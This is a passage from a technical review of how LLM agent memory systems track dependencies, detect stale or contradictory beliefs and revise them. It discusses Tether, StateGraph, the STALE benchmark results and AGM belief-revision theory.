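To measure how often this happens, the team built FALLOUT, which generates such histories for software, research and manufacturing. Its main dataset has 60 invented worlds and 720 requests to publish, covering 2,903 objects. A model that is not told the hypothesis writes the user's messages, and an agent without memory records each history once, so every memory system starts from the same conversations. When its memory stored separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that had a failure upstream. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away.

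In 657 cases, the agent relied on an outdated pass without checking it and had nothing about the failed object in its window. It published 645 of them. The limited window is only part of the explanation, because models often fail to connect information they can see. In another 318 cases, a record about the failed object was in view, and the agent still published 199. Letting the models that write and read the memory see the entire store reduced the overall rate from 62% to 25%, but made the memory section eight times as long.

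### How Tether withdraws a verdict

In Tether, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, the model that writes the memory adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions of the material it rests on. The links are recorded at this point because the material is usually still in view, the user having just pasted it. By the time some of it fails, the verdict is usually out of view. Whenever the agent later reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version on record, the program presents the old passing verdict as unsettled. The agent sees neither the links nor the reason for the change, and checks the object again.

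Tether applies Doyle's propagation to verdicts, with a safeguard that his system lacked. If Tether withdraws a good verdict by mistake, the agent loses one check and can carry on.

| Memory | Objects published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; verify everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
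| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, but any failure unsettles every earlier pass | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether let through 4 of 1,364 such objects, while the same memory without links let through 844. With Tether, the agent made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 needed to verify everything. The Mem0 figure is for its older design. A-MEM and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects instead of relying on what they returned. On a smaller dataset, the team told the agent to publish whatever its memory showed as passing. It published 37% of the upstream failures with A-MEM, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

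Marking every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure is as safe as Tether and needs no links, but it requires 32% more checks. This makes it a serious alternative where failures are rare. The gap in checks would probably widen in real use, because failures in FALLOUT come late and close together, whereas failures that occurred steadily would force the agent to verify nearly everything.

The team also tested two other ways of using the same links. In the first, the agent received the upstream records and had to reason about them itself, and it published 2.6% of the upstream failures. In the second, the program wrote the withdrawals into the store instead of recomputing them at each reading, and the rate was 2.0%. In that version, the models that maintained the memory read withdrawn verdicts as if somebody had stated them, and turned 53 of them back into passes. It seems safer to store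 only verdicts and links, and to compute from them which verdicts currently stand.

Tether withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts on versions that were still sound, in every case because a newer version of something upstream was on record. Rechecking a verdict doesn't permanently resolve this, because the newer version is still on record the next time the verdict is read. The rate may be much higher in a real registry, where many sound versions exist side by side.

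### When links are missing

In the main dataset, the writer recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true links, because the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for verification. On the smaller dataset, some dependencies arrived in a session of their own:

| When the dependency arrives | Links recorded | Upstream failures published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request for a verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
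| One verification session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Missing links explain almost all of the loss. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, but only 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. Part of the problem is that Tether stores links on verdicts. When a dependency arrived late, the writer had to attach it to an existing verdict, and it failed to do so for 74 of 236 links even though the verdict was in its window. The team suggests attaching links to the statements of dependency instead. In the licence example, "M was trained on D" would be a link of its own, and a program could follow it whether it arrived before or after the decision to sell M.

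The result also depends on the model that writes the memory. Most of the tests used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Tether still published only 0.6% of upstream failures. With two smaller Qwen models, it published 11% and 30%, compared with 84% and 78% for the memory without links. But the weaker Qwen model often did not record that an object had itself failed, and on those objects Tether did worse than the memory without links, publishing 24% compared with 9%.

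In a replay of 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language, the results depended heavily on whether the system detected the failure. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, Tether published none of the affected downstream objects, while the plain memory published 62% of them. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both memories published about two thirds of the versions it directly concerned. Tether still published none of the affected downstream objects, but only because its rule about newer versions had withdrawn the verdicts on them before the advisory came. Without that rule, it published 54% of them.

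All of these dependencies were stated outright in pasted records, so the experiments don't show whether a model could infer unstated ones. Wang and colleagues advise an agent with incomplete links to verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

Two other systems avoid having to extract dependencies by requiring someone to declare them. MemTX commits beliefs in transactions, as a database does, and repairs the records derived from a belief when someone retracts it. MemoRepair does the same for anything derived from a source that has become invalid. Both also need an explicit report of which record has failed. Wang and colleagues didn't test Tether against them because an ordinary conversation includes neither the declarations nor the report. Tether could find the dependencies and either of the other systems could then carry out the repair.

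### What propagation achieves when the dependencies are given

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of using dependencies separately from the problem of finding them, by giving the system the links between memories. Its benchmark has 100 short cases and 300 questions. Each case has six old memories and one new piece of evidence. The first memory supports a second, which a third uses. In the paper's example, an agent has planned a stay at a hotel and then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the old fact as superseded, the claim that rested on it as needing verification, and the decision based on that claim as only historical. It keeps the text of all three, so it can still answer questions about the past.

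PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 271 for the best competing method, which was modelled on A-MEM. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Accuracy fell from 99% to 83% without that step. Removing propagation along the links raised the number of errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). PACMI labelled every downstream memory correctly, but the paper doesn't count this as evidence that PACMI is better, since the right labels follow mechanically from the links the system was given.

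That is a weak result for propagation, probably because the cases were small. There were only six memories and the context had room for five entries, so it included the new evidence 98.7% of the time, and the answering model could usually work out the consequences itself. In FALLOUT, where the failure was often missing from the context, propagation made a very large difference. Both results would make sense if recorded links matter mainly when a store is too large for the model to read at once.

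PACMI's rules also don't account for a second reason. They assign each memory a state according to the type of link that leads to it, and if several paths lead to the same memory, it gets the most severe state. The separate agreement to sell M would therefore not preserve the conclusion about the launch. The benchmark can't reveal this fault because none of its cases contains a downstream memory that should survive.

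### Recovering dependencies that nobody stated

StateGraph tries to find dependencies that the conversation only implies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent believes that the user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at three o'clock is therefore feasible, and has a pending task to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the first belief, but doesn't mention the review.

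The system first collects pairs of beliefs that might be connected, such as those that concern the same task or that the user joined with "so we can". It then uses a language model to judge whether the second belief would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. The sale of M would not hold without the licence, so the link between them is strict. The security review would still hold, so the system drops that pair even though the review and the licence concern the same app. The link is weak if the answer is unclear or if the second belief already has other support.

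When a belief fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that strictly depend on it, unless they have independent support. It marks weakly dependent beliefs as uncertain if nothing else supports them. This restores Doyle's rule that one working justification is enough to keep a belief.

To test the design, the team wrote StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases labeled with what should change and what should survive. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a system withdraws more of the right consequences and fall when it adds wrong ones. For comparison, the team rebuilt CUPMem, a memory system from STALE, a benchmark of implicit conflicts.

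| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Whole history in the context | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2% of the beliefs that should have stayed. Removing the counterfactual question raised this to 19.0%, and removing the search for independent support raised it to 21.0%, so following every plausible link makes the system withdraw many beliefs it should keep.

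The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Each column is based on 10 to 15 cases, which the team wrote itself, and the team ran no significance tests. It can no longer tell from its records how many runs went into each figure, and it left out its results on actions because it couldn't reconstruct them. The same language model proposes the links, judges them and looks for other support, so it may repeat a mistake at every stage.

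StateGraph is much worse at finding links than its final score suggests. Its first stage found 62.5% of the true dependencies, and 47.0% remained after the next stage sorted them by direction and type. Yet the system overlooked only 10.8% of the consequences, which is hard to explain when it missed so many links. The paper notes that a missed link to a belief that should survive anyway doesn't count against the final score, which may account for part of the gap. Tether found nearly every link when users stated them alongside the verdicts. The contrast suggests that extraction is now harder than propagation, which Doyle had largely worked out by 1979. Tether, PACMI and StateGraph have the same first author, Yiqi Wang, who also co-wrote MemTX, so independent tests would be especially useful.

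### Whether the reasons are worth keeping

Some philosophers have argued that a reasoner should not keep track of its reasons at all. Doyle's system is the standard example of the foundations theory, under which an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. Under the rival coherence theory, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, wherever it came from. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in 1986 by citing experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often kept believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. He also thought it rational to keep a belief until a special reason against it turns up.

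Doyle replied that a program doesn't have to reason as people do, and that people might prefer a tool that reasons better than they can. He also showed that his system could express Harman's principle by giving every belief a justification with an empty inlist and the outlist "someone has directly challenged this belief". This neatly answers the charge that his approach has no place for the principle. In the licence example, though, the principle would keep both the sale of M and the launch of the app in after the licence had gone, because nobody has directly challenged either. The plain memory in FALLOUT did much the same when it kept old verdicts that nobody had questioned.

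In 1990 another philosopher, Peter Gärdenfors, objected that keeping track of where beliefs come from is "intellectually extremely costly" and hardly worth it, because a justification is seldom withdrawn. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors didn't analyze how much work it takes. If all outlists are empty, the time to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, but with outlists it can grow exponentially. Tether's links took up 11% of its store and raised the number of tokens used for writing by 21%, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The team estimates that Tether uses fewer tokens overall than verifying everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens, and that this threshold is lower if the memory serves more requests. Storage and computation are therefore no longer much of an objection, though the effort of capturing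 links correctly still is. Gärdenfors may also be right that withdrawals are rare in ordinary use. FALLOUT can't be used to test this, because every world in it has several planted failures.

Gärdenfors also argued that an agent need not record reasons separately if it ranks its beliefs by how unwilling it is to give them up. If an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and a suitable ranking makes it give up the second belief whenever it gives up the first, then the rain was evidently its reason for believing in the hat. Doyle answered that this test fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If the licence and the separate agreement each permit the sale of M, an agent that gives up its belief in either one still believes the sale is permitted, so by this test neither is a reason. A company therefore could not learn from the ranking why it may sell M.

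*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, but this does not settle which kind of record is easier to keep. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, observe that early systems such as Doyle's were practical but lacked a theory of rational revision, while the later theory takes too much computation to apply exactly at a large scale. Recording reasons is more practical for a system that reads messages, because people may well write that M was trained on D, but hardly anyone writes down how reluctant they would be to give up each of their beliefs.

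Doyle also pointed out that a program can record reasons without applying them at every step. Later versions of his system used them to revise beliefs only where that seemed worthwhile. The assistant could likewise record every link as it arrives, answer routine questions from its stored beliefs, and trace the reasons in full before it sells a model or launches an app.

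## Detecting contradictions

Tracing reasons helps only after a conflict has been found. Doyle left finding conflicts to the reasoner. A language-model system has to find them among sentences from messages and documents, where two incompatible statements may have no words in common. It can use four kinds of check, and those that find more conflicts usually require more computation.

### From a lookup to a solver

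The check that needs the least computation covers attributes that have only one value at a time, such as a person's date of birth or whether dataset D currently allows commercial use. If the store files each belief under its subject and attribute, a program can find a conflicting value with one lookup, however large the store is. MemStrata's rule for replacing outdated facts works this way. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that adding a similar rule to a deployed memory system helped more than the system's own decisions about what to update. The rule groups entries whose keys roughly match and keeps the latest, with no extra model calls. The benchmark's design favours keeping the latest value, so the result isn't a measure of accuracy. The lookup also gives false alarms when an attribute can have several values, such as the languages a person speaks. It can't connect the licence for D with the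 launch of the app, because these have different keys.

An entailment classifier can compare sentences that don't share a key. It is usually a fairly small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system built around such classifiers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model is asked for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and its most likely answer to each question is Tbilisi. The classifier detects that the two answers conflict, and ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

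BeliefBank had needed 4,060 hand-collected rules to find such conflicts. Mitchell and colleagues compared the classifier with those rules on yes-or-no questions about 85 things, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. With the smaller of two question-answering models, the classifier raised the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the rules raised it to 0.86. The classifier therefore did better, at least on simple general knowledge. But the best classifier differed from task to task, and the team had to tune how confident it must be before the system used its output.

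More recent classifiers are accurate on short statements. In *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), a classifier correctly judged about 91% of statements containing a single fact, and 94% of its contradiction verdicts were correct. For statements with two facts, a method that judged each fact separately and combined the verdicts was correct in only 79% of its contradiction verdicts. This difference is another reason to keep entries small.

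The classifier's labels are a poor fit for a memory that changes over time. StateAuditor, from *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), checks a drafted answer against a user's history and marks the answer's assumptions as valid, stale or unknown. Replacing these verdicts with entailment labels lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 53.7%. The label "contradicted" doesn't supply the current value or provide a way to mark a question as unresolved.

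StateAuditor and many other recent memory systems use a general-purpose language model for the comparison instead. A search finds the stored beliefs most likely to matter, and the model checks whether the new information changes any of them. A large model can use background knowledge that a small classifier lacks, but it can only check the beliefs that the search returns. Sun and He found that a remark about a new lease may share no words with either the user's old address or a later question about weekend plans. They therefore added a search for remarks that suggest a change in someone's life, followed by a search for earlier statements that the change might affect. On a development sample, this raised the share of cases in which the search returned both the old and the new statement from 12.5% to 70.8%. The share was 58.0% on the full set of 400 cases.

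Models can also miss a contradiction when the conflicting statements are all in the prompt. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of logical premises, some of which were inconsistent. Five instruction-tuned models scored zero at detecting the inconsistency, and two larger ones failed almost completely. They seem to have followed the chain to an answer without checking whether its premises could all be true. Models trained to reason did better, but none was reliable. A system that uses a model for this check should therefore ask it directly whether the statements conflict.

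The most demanding check uses a solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. Somebody must first translate the beliefs into a formal language and write rules such as "the company may sell a model only if it may use all of the model's training data commercially". If the statements and rules can't all be true together, the solver can report a conflict and often identify a small group of statements responsible for it. The wording of the original sentences doesn't matter. If the solver finds no conflict, none exists under the given rules, but it will miss any conflict that depends on a rule nobody wrote. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, though writing the rules and translating ordinary sentences often takes more work.

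### Why comparing every pair fails

A store with n beliefs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 beliefs that is 499,500 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would raise about 5,000 false alarms. If the store had 20 real conflicts and the classifier found them all, about one flag in 250 would be correct. A person who spent one minute on each flag would need more than 80 hours to check them all.

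High scores on a test set don't remove this problem. Suppose a third of the test pairs in *Atomic-SNLI* were contradictions, a common proportion in such data. The published precision and recall (the share of real contradictions found) would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the other pairs. At that rate, the store with 1,000 beliefs would produce about 15,000 false alarms. The real number could be higher or lower, because most pairs in a store are unrelated and a test set may contain few such pairs.

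Checking each belief when it arrives takes less computation. With a 1% error rate, comparing one new belief with 1,000 old ones gives about ten false alarms, while comparing it with the 20 most relevant gives about one for every five new beliefs. Most practical systems therefore search for relevant beliefs first, and miss conflicts with beliefs the search doesn't return.

Even a perfect check of every pair would miss some conflicts. Consider these three statements:

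- M was trained on D.
- Nobody may sell a model trained on D.
- The company may sell M.

Any two of them can be true together, but all three can't. A store with 1,000 beliefs has about 166 million groups of three, far too many for a model to examine. A solver avoids listing the groups, but it needs the statements in formal terms. The assistant can also derive conclusions as beliefs arrive. From the first two statements, it can conclude that the company may not sell M, which directly contradicts the third. This reduces a conflict among three beliefs to one between two, but only if the assistant draws that conclusion.

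### STALE and implicit conflicts

In the licence example, the notice about D never mentions the app. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark for such implicit conflicts, which they published in May 2026. Suppose an earlier message mₒ supports a belief that some attribute a of the user has the value vₒ(a), and a new message mₙ arrives. The conflict is implicit if two conditions hold:

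1. Given ordinary knowledge of the world, K, the new message implies that the old value no longer holds: mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬vₒ(a).
2. No message after mₒ, including mₙ itself, explicitly denies the old value, corrects it or says that it is out of date.

In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who has described Seattle as home later talks about arranging utilities for an apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which undermines a belief about another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention commuting, but an assistant that knows about the leg shouldn't plan a bike ride to the office.

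Some of the examples do not meet the formal definition, because the new message makes the old belief doubtful without logically ruling it out. Someone can rent an apartment in Portland and keep a home in Seattle. In another Type II example, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. This is supposed to show that the user has moved, but they might be on holiday. In such cases, the sensible response is often to ask the user.

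Chao and colleagues built the benchmark from 104 attributes of everyday life, such as commuting, health and debt. One language model wrote an old statement, and another wrote a later one that implicitly undermined it. A model then checked each pair, and people reviewed and edited the results. The team hid the two statements in separate sessions of a 50-session history of about 150,000 tokens. The other sessions came from an existing benchmark, and the team filtered out any that might affect the old belief.

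STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type, and three queries for each scenario, making 1,200 in all. Here is how the queries work for the cyclist:

- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old belief still holds: does the user still commute by bike?
- **Premise resistance** assumes that it holds: since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes a practical request that depends on the new situation without mentioning it: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

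A language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed with people's 95.8% of the time. The table shows some of the results. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini. The other entries are models that had the conversation history in their context windows (cut to fit for GPT-4o-mini). The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the benchmark's undated code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The other scores date from May 2026.

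| System | Direct question, Type I / II | False premise, Type I / II | Practical request, Type I / II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21.0% | 10.0% / 9.0% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
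| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without an added memory system. It usually detected a Type I change when asked about it, but when the query assumed the outdated premise, it accepted that premise in 70% of the same scenarios. Type II conflicts were harder for nearly every system, presumably because the model had to infer a consequence as well as detect a change.

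Every STALE scenario contains a conflict, so the overall score doesn't penalise false alarms. An answer to a direct question counts as correct if the model recognises that the old belief may no longer be valid. A system that doubted every old belief would therefore do very well on these questions, though it would be of little use. Interpreting STALE scores also requires results from a test on beliefs that haven't changed.

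### Retrieving new evidence without acting on it

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at the failures of LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When a new statement arrived, LightMem's search often found the old one it should be compared with, but the comparison then failed. The search placed the old statement among the three most relevant entries in 60.5% of cases, yet the system flagged only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

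Because the old entries stayed in memory unchanged, they competed with the new evidence whenever somebody asked a question:

| Query | New evidence among the 20 entries retrieved | Wrong answers when it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Practical request | 67.8% | 78.6% |

For direct questions, the old evidence ranked first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence 5.2%. This is understandable, since a question about cycling resembles an old message about cycling more than a message about a broken leg. But ranking doesn't fully explain the errors, because most answers to practical requests were also wrong, even though the old evidence ranked first for only 25.5% of them. These figures come from a system using GPT-4o-mini, which was already weak by 2026, so a stronger model might make better use of the same entries.

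CUPMem, the team's own prototype, resolves conflicts when new information arrives. It files memories under a fixed set of topics such as health, location and routine. When a new session changes one topic, the system searches that topic, any others the change might affect, and a few more memories from the whole store. For the broken leg, it would search memories about the user's routine as well as their health. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. The system answers later questions using only active memories, and it blocks premises that it has marked as outdated.

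CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were on false premises, where the plain model had scored zero. When asked directly, CUPMem was also nearly as good at Type II as at Type I, which suggests that searching related topics helped. But it handled only 32% of practical requests correctly for Type I and 43% for Type II, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. An explicit check can make a weak model good at noticing that a belief is out of date, but the model may still give advice that ignores the change.

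CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also depends on a fixed scheme of topics that somebody has to write in advance. The team wrote the scheme separately from the list of attributes used to build the benchmark, but both cover a user's everyday life. A company's licences and software releases would need a different scheme.

### Scores since May 2026

Later studies used newer models, but they often changed the test as well:

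| Published | System and main model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Retrieval only, Claude Sonnet 5 | All 400 scenarios | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | StateAuditor, Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.5 | All 400 scenarios | 73.6% |
| September 2026 | TRACE, Gemini 3 Flash | Type II only, adapted | 88.8% |
| September 2026 | CUPMem, Qwen3.5-122B | 60 Type II episodes, adapted | 80.6% |
| November 2026 | StateGraph, DeepSeek V4 Flash | STALE | 52.0% |
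| November 2026 | CUPMem rebuilt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | STALE | 51.7% |

The high scores for September come from *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which turned the scenarios into a different task. An agent leaves a team, four others change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old notes. TRACE first scans for events that might affect a note, then has a model verify each suspected conflict. With Gemini 3 Flash, TRACE scored 88.8%, but the best simpler method already scored 70.3% on this task, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in May. With Qwen3.5-122B, TRACE scored 52.3%, and removing its check for implicit conflicts lowered this by about 26 percentage points.

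CUPMem's overall score was 68.0%, 80.6% or 51.7%, depending on the model, the test and the version of the system. Its token use also varied. In a direct comparison on the 60 episodes, it used about 2 million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE, which scored 58.9%. The rebuilt version comes from the StateGraph study by Wang and colleagues, and its score is too close to StateGraph's to tell which system is better. None of these studies tested the strongest models available by December 2026, and plain models may well do better now.

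Sun and He also measured false alarms, using 277 cases they wrote. An earlier version of StateAuditor caught 97.5% of real changes but also marked 5% to 58% of unchanged beliefs as stale, depending on the kind of case. The newer version reduced that to 0% to 5% and still caught 87.5% of the changes. Before this version treats a belief as replaced, a program checks that the quoted evidence exists in memory and that the new statement is later than the old one. In a separate test, that program rejected all 900 proposals that broke its rules, but it also accepted all 290 proposals in which the evidence was real and in the right order but the later statement did not replace the earlier one. Checking quotations and dates takes little computation and is worthwhile, but a model or a person still has to judge whether the meanings conflict.

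### When both statements should stay

A correct check can still flag two statements that are both true. They may describe different times, apply under different conditions or report what different people think:

| Difference | Apparent conflict | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | D allows commercial use; D forbids commercial use | The dates for which each holds |
| Temporary exception | The company may sell M; sales of M are suspended this week | The general permission, with an exception that expires |
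| Scope | D is free; D requires a paid licence | Free for research, paid for commercial use |
| Speaker | The notice is genuine; the notice is forged | Who made each claim |

StateGraph has separate labels for several of these cases. It can label a new statement that concerns the same matter as an old one as consistent, a duplicate, an update, an explicit conflict, an implicit invalidation, a temporary exception or uncertain. A temporary exception limits the old belief without replacing it, so the belief applies again when the exception ends. With only the labels "contradiction" and "no contradiction", a system would have to discard the permission to sell M or ignore the suspension.

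Current memory systems handle some kinds of conflict better than others. *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds: dynamic conflicts, where a fact changes over time; static conflicts, where memories disagree about an unchanged fact; and conditional conflicts, where the right answer depends on the circumstances. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, Mem0 answered 77% of the conditional questions correctly but only 12% of the dynamic ones. Memobase answered 24% of the conditional questions correctly and 41% of the dynamic ones.

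A correct answer also doesn't show that the system detected a conflict. Memobase answered 42% of the static questions correctly but scored only 7% on resolving the contradictory memories. It may sometimes have retrieved the right memory without comparing it with the wrong one. If the next search returned the wrong memory first, it could give the opposite answer.

Some conflicts are real disagreements that the system can't settle. Suppose one lawyer thinks the licence for D covers models trained before the withdrawal, and another thinks it doesn't. Both have read the same text, and neither opinion is out of date. Keeping only the more recent opinion would hide a legal risk from the person deciding whether to launch. The assistant should store both opinions with their sources and mark the question as unresolved. It should tell the user that the lawyers disagree, but it can still recommend delaying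 the launch.

### The preface paradox

A belief store should also tolerate one kind of inconsistency. An author may check and believe every sentence in a book, yet write in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. The sentences and the preface can't all be true, but believing each of them seems reasonable. The philosopher David Makinson described this preface paradox in 1965.

The same thing happens with probabilities. If a store holds 100 independent beliefs, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is

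0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The store therefore probably contains an error, even though nobody has reason to doubt any particular entry. With 1,000 such beliefs, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.00004.

Now suppose somebody adds the statement "at least one of these 1,000 beliefs is false". It is more than 99.99% likely to be true, so it qualifies as a belief. A solver would correctly report that the 1,001 statements can't all be true. Dropping any one of them would remove the contradiction, but each is at least 99% likely to be true. A system that accepts everything above some threshold and also requires complete consistency would therefore have to drop a well-supported belief. It would be better to record the expected error rate as a fact about the store and keep it out of the set of statements that the solver checks.

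The calculation matters more when a decision depends on many beliefs. If a launch is safe only when 100 independent conditions hold, and the assistant is 99% sure of each, it should be only 37% sure that the launch is safe. Checking each condition separately against a 95% threshold would still approve the launch. Real beliefs are rarely independent, though. If all 100 came from one document and were either all true or all false, the probability that they were all true would be 99%. The recorded provenance can show which beliefs share a source, and therefore how inaccurate simple multiplication is likely to be.

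## Choosing which belief to give up

Once a system has found a real conflict, it must decide which belief to drop. If the store holds both "the company may use D commercially" and "the company may not use D commercially", logic shows that one of them is false but not which one. The standard theory for making this choice, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors is the philosopher who thought that keeping track of reasons was hardly worth the effort.

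### The AGM theory

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set:

- Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes enough beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
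- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision is therefore a contraction followed by an expansion. The agent first gives up the belief that p is false (¬p) and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Six basic postulates state what any rational revision must do:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it |
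| Success | The result contains p |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond what K and p together imply |
| Vacuity | If p doesn't contradict K, the agent loses no beliefs |
| Consistency | The result contains no contradiction, unless p contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent versions of p lead to the same result |

Two supplementary postulates cover learning p and q together. If q is compatible with what the agent believes after revising by p, learning both at once must have the same effect as revising by p and then adding q.

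The idea behind the postulates is minimal change: an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. But there may be several ways to do this. Suppose a store holds three beliefs:

- The company may use D commercially.
- M's only training data was D.
- If both of these are true, the company may sell M.

The company then learns that it may not sell M. The agent must give up at least one of the three beliefs, and any two of them are consistent with the new information. Each of these pairs is a remainder, AGM's term for a largest acceptable subset of the beliefs. A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. If the agent can't choose between giving up the permission and giving up the training record, it gives up both and keeps only the rule.

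The agent can also rank its beliefs and give up the lowest-ranked ones first. Gärdenfors proposed this ranking, called epistemic entrenchment, in place of recorded reasons. A law of nature would usually rank above a single observation because it explains more.

The postulates don't guarantee minimal change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent satisfies them even if it discards all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them, and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. An assistant that worked this way would discard its beliefs about the security review as soon as it recorded that the licence for D had ended. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

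The most disputed postulate is Recovery, which requires that if an agent gives up p (contraction) and then adds p again, all its old beliefs come back. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either came from the novel.

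### What the theory leaves open

AGM assumes that the agent already has a ranking of its beliefs. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Park considers three ways to rank the beliefs in an agent's memory: by how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and how confident a model is in it. None suits every belief. The latest statement of a preference should usually take precedence, but a factual claim doesn't become more reliable because someone repeated it recently. Park suggests that different kinds of belief may need different rankings, which someone would have to combine when beliefs of different kinds conflict.

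The theory also offers little guidance on repeated revision. Its postulates govern a single change and don't ensure sensible behaviour over a series of changes, which *Dynamics of Beliefs* identifies as one of their main problems. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997. One covers the case where a later message contradicts an earlier one. If the assistant hears that D forbids commercial use and then that D allows it, the assistant should end up with the beliefs it would have had after hearing only the second message. The permissions to sell M and launch the app would then come back, whereas AGM alone would allow them to stay lost. Researchers still disagree about which rules for repeated revision are right.

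The Success postulate requires the agent to believe whatever it is told, which is a poor rule for an assistant that reads email. In a variant called semi-revision, the agent first adds the new statement and then restores consistency by giving up either that statement or some of the old ones.

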